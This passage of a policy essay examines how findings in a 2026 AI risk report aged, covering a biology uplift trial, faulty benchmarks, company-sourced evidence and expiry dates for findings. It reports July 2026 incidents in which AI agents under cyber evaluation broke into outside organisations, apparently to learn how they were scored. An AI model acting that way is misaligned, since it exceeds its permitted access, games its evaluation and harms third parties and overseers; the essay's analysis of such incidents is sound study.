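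### A trial that found no difference

New evidence can also make an old finding look too alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants, was published in February 2026, the same month as the edition. It compared novices who could use AI models for laboratory work with novices who had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

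The 2026 edition found that tests "could not rule out" meaningful help, and this trial can't rule it out either, so it would be a mistake for the official to conclude that the companies had worried about nothing. The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group. If the models had doubled the novices' chances, a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

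The two findings also concern different things. The companies mainly tested what their models know and how well they can advise, while the trial tested whether beginners could carry out the work, which also takes steady hands and practice. AISI's finding that novices with AI were much more likely to write a feasible protocol is compatible with the trial's result, because writing a protocol doesn't require hands-on skill.

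The trial is still good evidence against a dramatic effect. If mid-2025 models had enabled 40% of novices to succeed, about 30 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but four did. An official who thought anyone with a chatbot could do this work in 2025 should change her mind.

She can't draw the same conclusion about the models of 2026, which the participants never used, or about people with scientific training. Researchers need months to recruit novices, run the experiment and analyse the results, so such a trial will nearly always describe models that companies have already replaced. Its results will stay useful for longer if other researchers repeat the same tasks with newer models to see whether the success rate has risen.

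Bengio and colleagues allowed for such a result in the chapter. There, but not on the front pages, they called the evidence of real-world help "mixed", wrote that larger studies were needed, and mentioned another study, jointly funded by an industry consortium called the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Other findings aged because someone re-examined an old measurement. Bengio and colleagues illustrated recent progress by charting scores on several widely used benchmarks, or sets of test questions. Within five months of publication, two of these benchmarks turned out to have serious faults.

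SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair problems. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, which it had picked because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes their scores too high. An official has no way to tell which of these opposing effects was larger for a given model.

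The other was FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Bengio's o3 note, which corrected the 2025 edition, had also included FrontierMath in its chart, along with SWE-bench, so the correction relied partly on the same kind of evidence.

Readers had been warned about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. The first Key Update cited an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which models reproduced up to 35% of the problem text word for word. An official who had read those warnings would have expected scores to be too high, but would have had less reason to expect errors in the answer keys.

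The general finding that models got much better at programming and mathematics still holds, because it doesn't depend on these two benchmarks. The exact scores are less reliable, and so are forecasts that refer to them. Checking the experts' forecast of 55% accuracy by 2027 on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems now requires choosing a version of the problems. The choice may not matter much, because in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in the corrected version. That suggests the experts were far too cautious about the easier ones.

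### Where a finding depends on companies

External reviewers can do little about a source that only its authors can check, but the 2026 edition at least helps readers find such sources. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors work for one. In the section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 different references (22%) have an asterisk, though the share varies widely between findings.

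| Finding in the section | References | With an asterisk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices | 5 | 5 |
| Leading models approach or exceed experts on tests relevant to weapons (a chart) | 4 | 4 |
| A recent uplift study found substantial help | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier uplift studies found little or no help | 2 | 1 |
| AI can give substantially more help than the internet alone | 3 | 2 |

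The finding the official cares about comes entirely from companies, although independent researchers supplied most of the section's material on other subjects, such as specialised biological software and the screening of DNA orders. She can check the finding's source in a few minutes, without knowing any biology, by looking up the references cited after it.

The asterisks understate industry involvement. The Frontier Model Forum's members are AI companies, but its reference has no asterisk, and neither does a paper with exactly half its authors at a company. The asterisks also don't show whether a company had a stake in the result.

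Company evidence also ages differently from published experiments, because the company decides whether to renew it. Independent researchers can repeat a published experiment when a new model comes out. But if a developer drops a test or changes its danger threshold, the writers of the next edition of a risk summary may have nothing to compare with the old result.

### Loss of control after July 2026

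Incidents disclosed five months after publication gave readers more reason to recheck the passages on loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies reported further incidents in September.

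Bengio and colleagues wrote in their executive summary that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss of control risks. This may still be true by their strict definition, because the companies were able to stop the agents.

Some of their supporting statements now look outdated. They wrote that researchers had seen the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary forms and in particular laboratory settings, and that models which behaved this way typically failed in basic ways or got caught. In July the agents reached a real company's systems. They were caught, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An official who had taken the statement to mean that the developer would detect such behaviour in time would have been wrong.

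Other passages hold up well. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly find loopholes in their evaluations, scoring well without doing what the evaluators intended. METR thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, which is close to what the warning described. Bengio and colleagues also identified access and permissions as important, but they discussed these mostly for deployed systems, whereas the agents in these incidents were still being tested.

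The incidents leave the likelihood of a catastrophe uncertain. A sceptic who relies on monitoring can point out that people noticed and stopped the agents, and a worried expert can reply that they noticed too late to prevent the break-in. But both would now be arguing about events that outsiders have investigated, which is better than arguing about a laboratory test in which researchers had told a model to succeed at all costs.

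Bengio and colleagues' statement about "current systems" became misleading partly because of the word "current." They used evidence published before December 2025, so the phrase meant systems that researchers had studied by then. A minister who read the statement aloud in August 2026 would have been describing newer systems, for which the report contained no evidence.

### Updates, correction logs and expiry dates

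Findings about what AI can't do go out of date much faster than findings about what it can. A statement that no model can do a task becomes false as soon as one does it. Later evidence can show that a model's success came from a bad test or a fluke, but new models don't make the original finding false. In a table in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, but officials should now check the table's entry on mathematics and science problems before repeating it.

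Writers could therefore give such findings an expiry date. By the earlier formula, if readers can tolerate an error of a factor of k, a figure that doubles every d months lasts for d × log₂(k) months. With a doubling time of four months, that is four months for a factor of 2 and a little over two months for a factor of 1.5. If the half-hour figure dates from the same measurements as the two-hour one in the October update, it passed the factor-of-2 limit at about the time the edition came out.

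Most findings don't grow steadily, so an event would work better than a date for marking when readers should look for newer evidence. For the biological finding, that event could be the publication of an uplift trial with 2026 models. For the statement about current systems and loss of control, it could have been the first confirmed break-in by a company's own AI agents.

People could misuse expiry dates. A company that opposed a rule could dismiss the evidence behind it as expired, even if newer evidence was likely to be worse. A ministry with no specialists might drop an old finding and have nothing to replace it. The label should therefore read "check again after" and state what to assume if readers can't check. For the time horizon, they could assume the figure has gone up.

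Correction logs help readers tell whether a number changed because the writers made a mistake or because the world changed. This matters because only a mistake counts against the writers' competence. METR and Epoch AI both make the distinction fairly easy to see. METR published the effect of its March correction, and Epoch gave the repaired FrontierMath problems a new version number. An AI panel could do the same for each of its findings, as the IPCC does with its procedure for investigating possible errors.

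The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page for the 2026 edition gives the publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early. The page also shows an update date of 1 June 2026, which a hurried official could mistake for the date of the evidence, though the evidence ended six months earlier. An official who copies a finding into a memo should record when the evidence ended, since neither date on the page is that date.

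A log also has to reach people who have already copied a finding. The UN Panel, for example, relied on the October 2025 update for its passage on biological threats, so a correction to that update would not have appeared in the Panel's report unless somebody had told its members.

More frequent updates would help most with findings that officials are about to use. The first two Key Updates each covered a broad subject, which takes time to write about and review. A two-page note on the biology trial would have needed only a few specialists to check, and could have explained within weeks why the result didn't contradict the February edition. Short notes would also have suited the benchmark audits and the July incidents.

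Somebody has to update risk summaries between editions, and it isn't clear that anyone had the time. The British government's contract with Mila ended in March 2026, before METR's three-hour result, the corrected FrontierMath problems and the July incidents.
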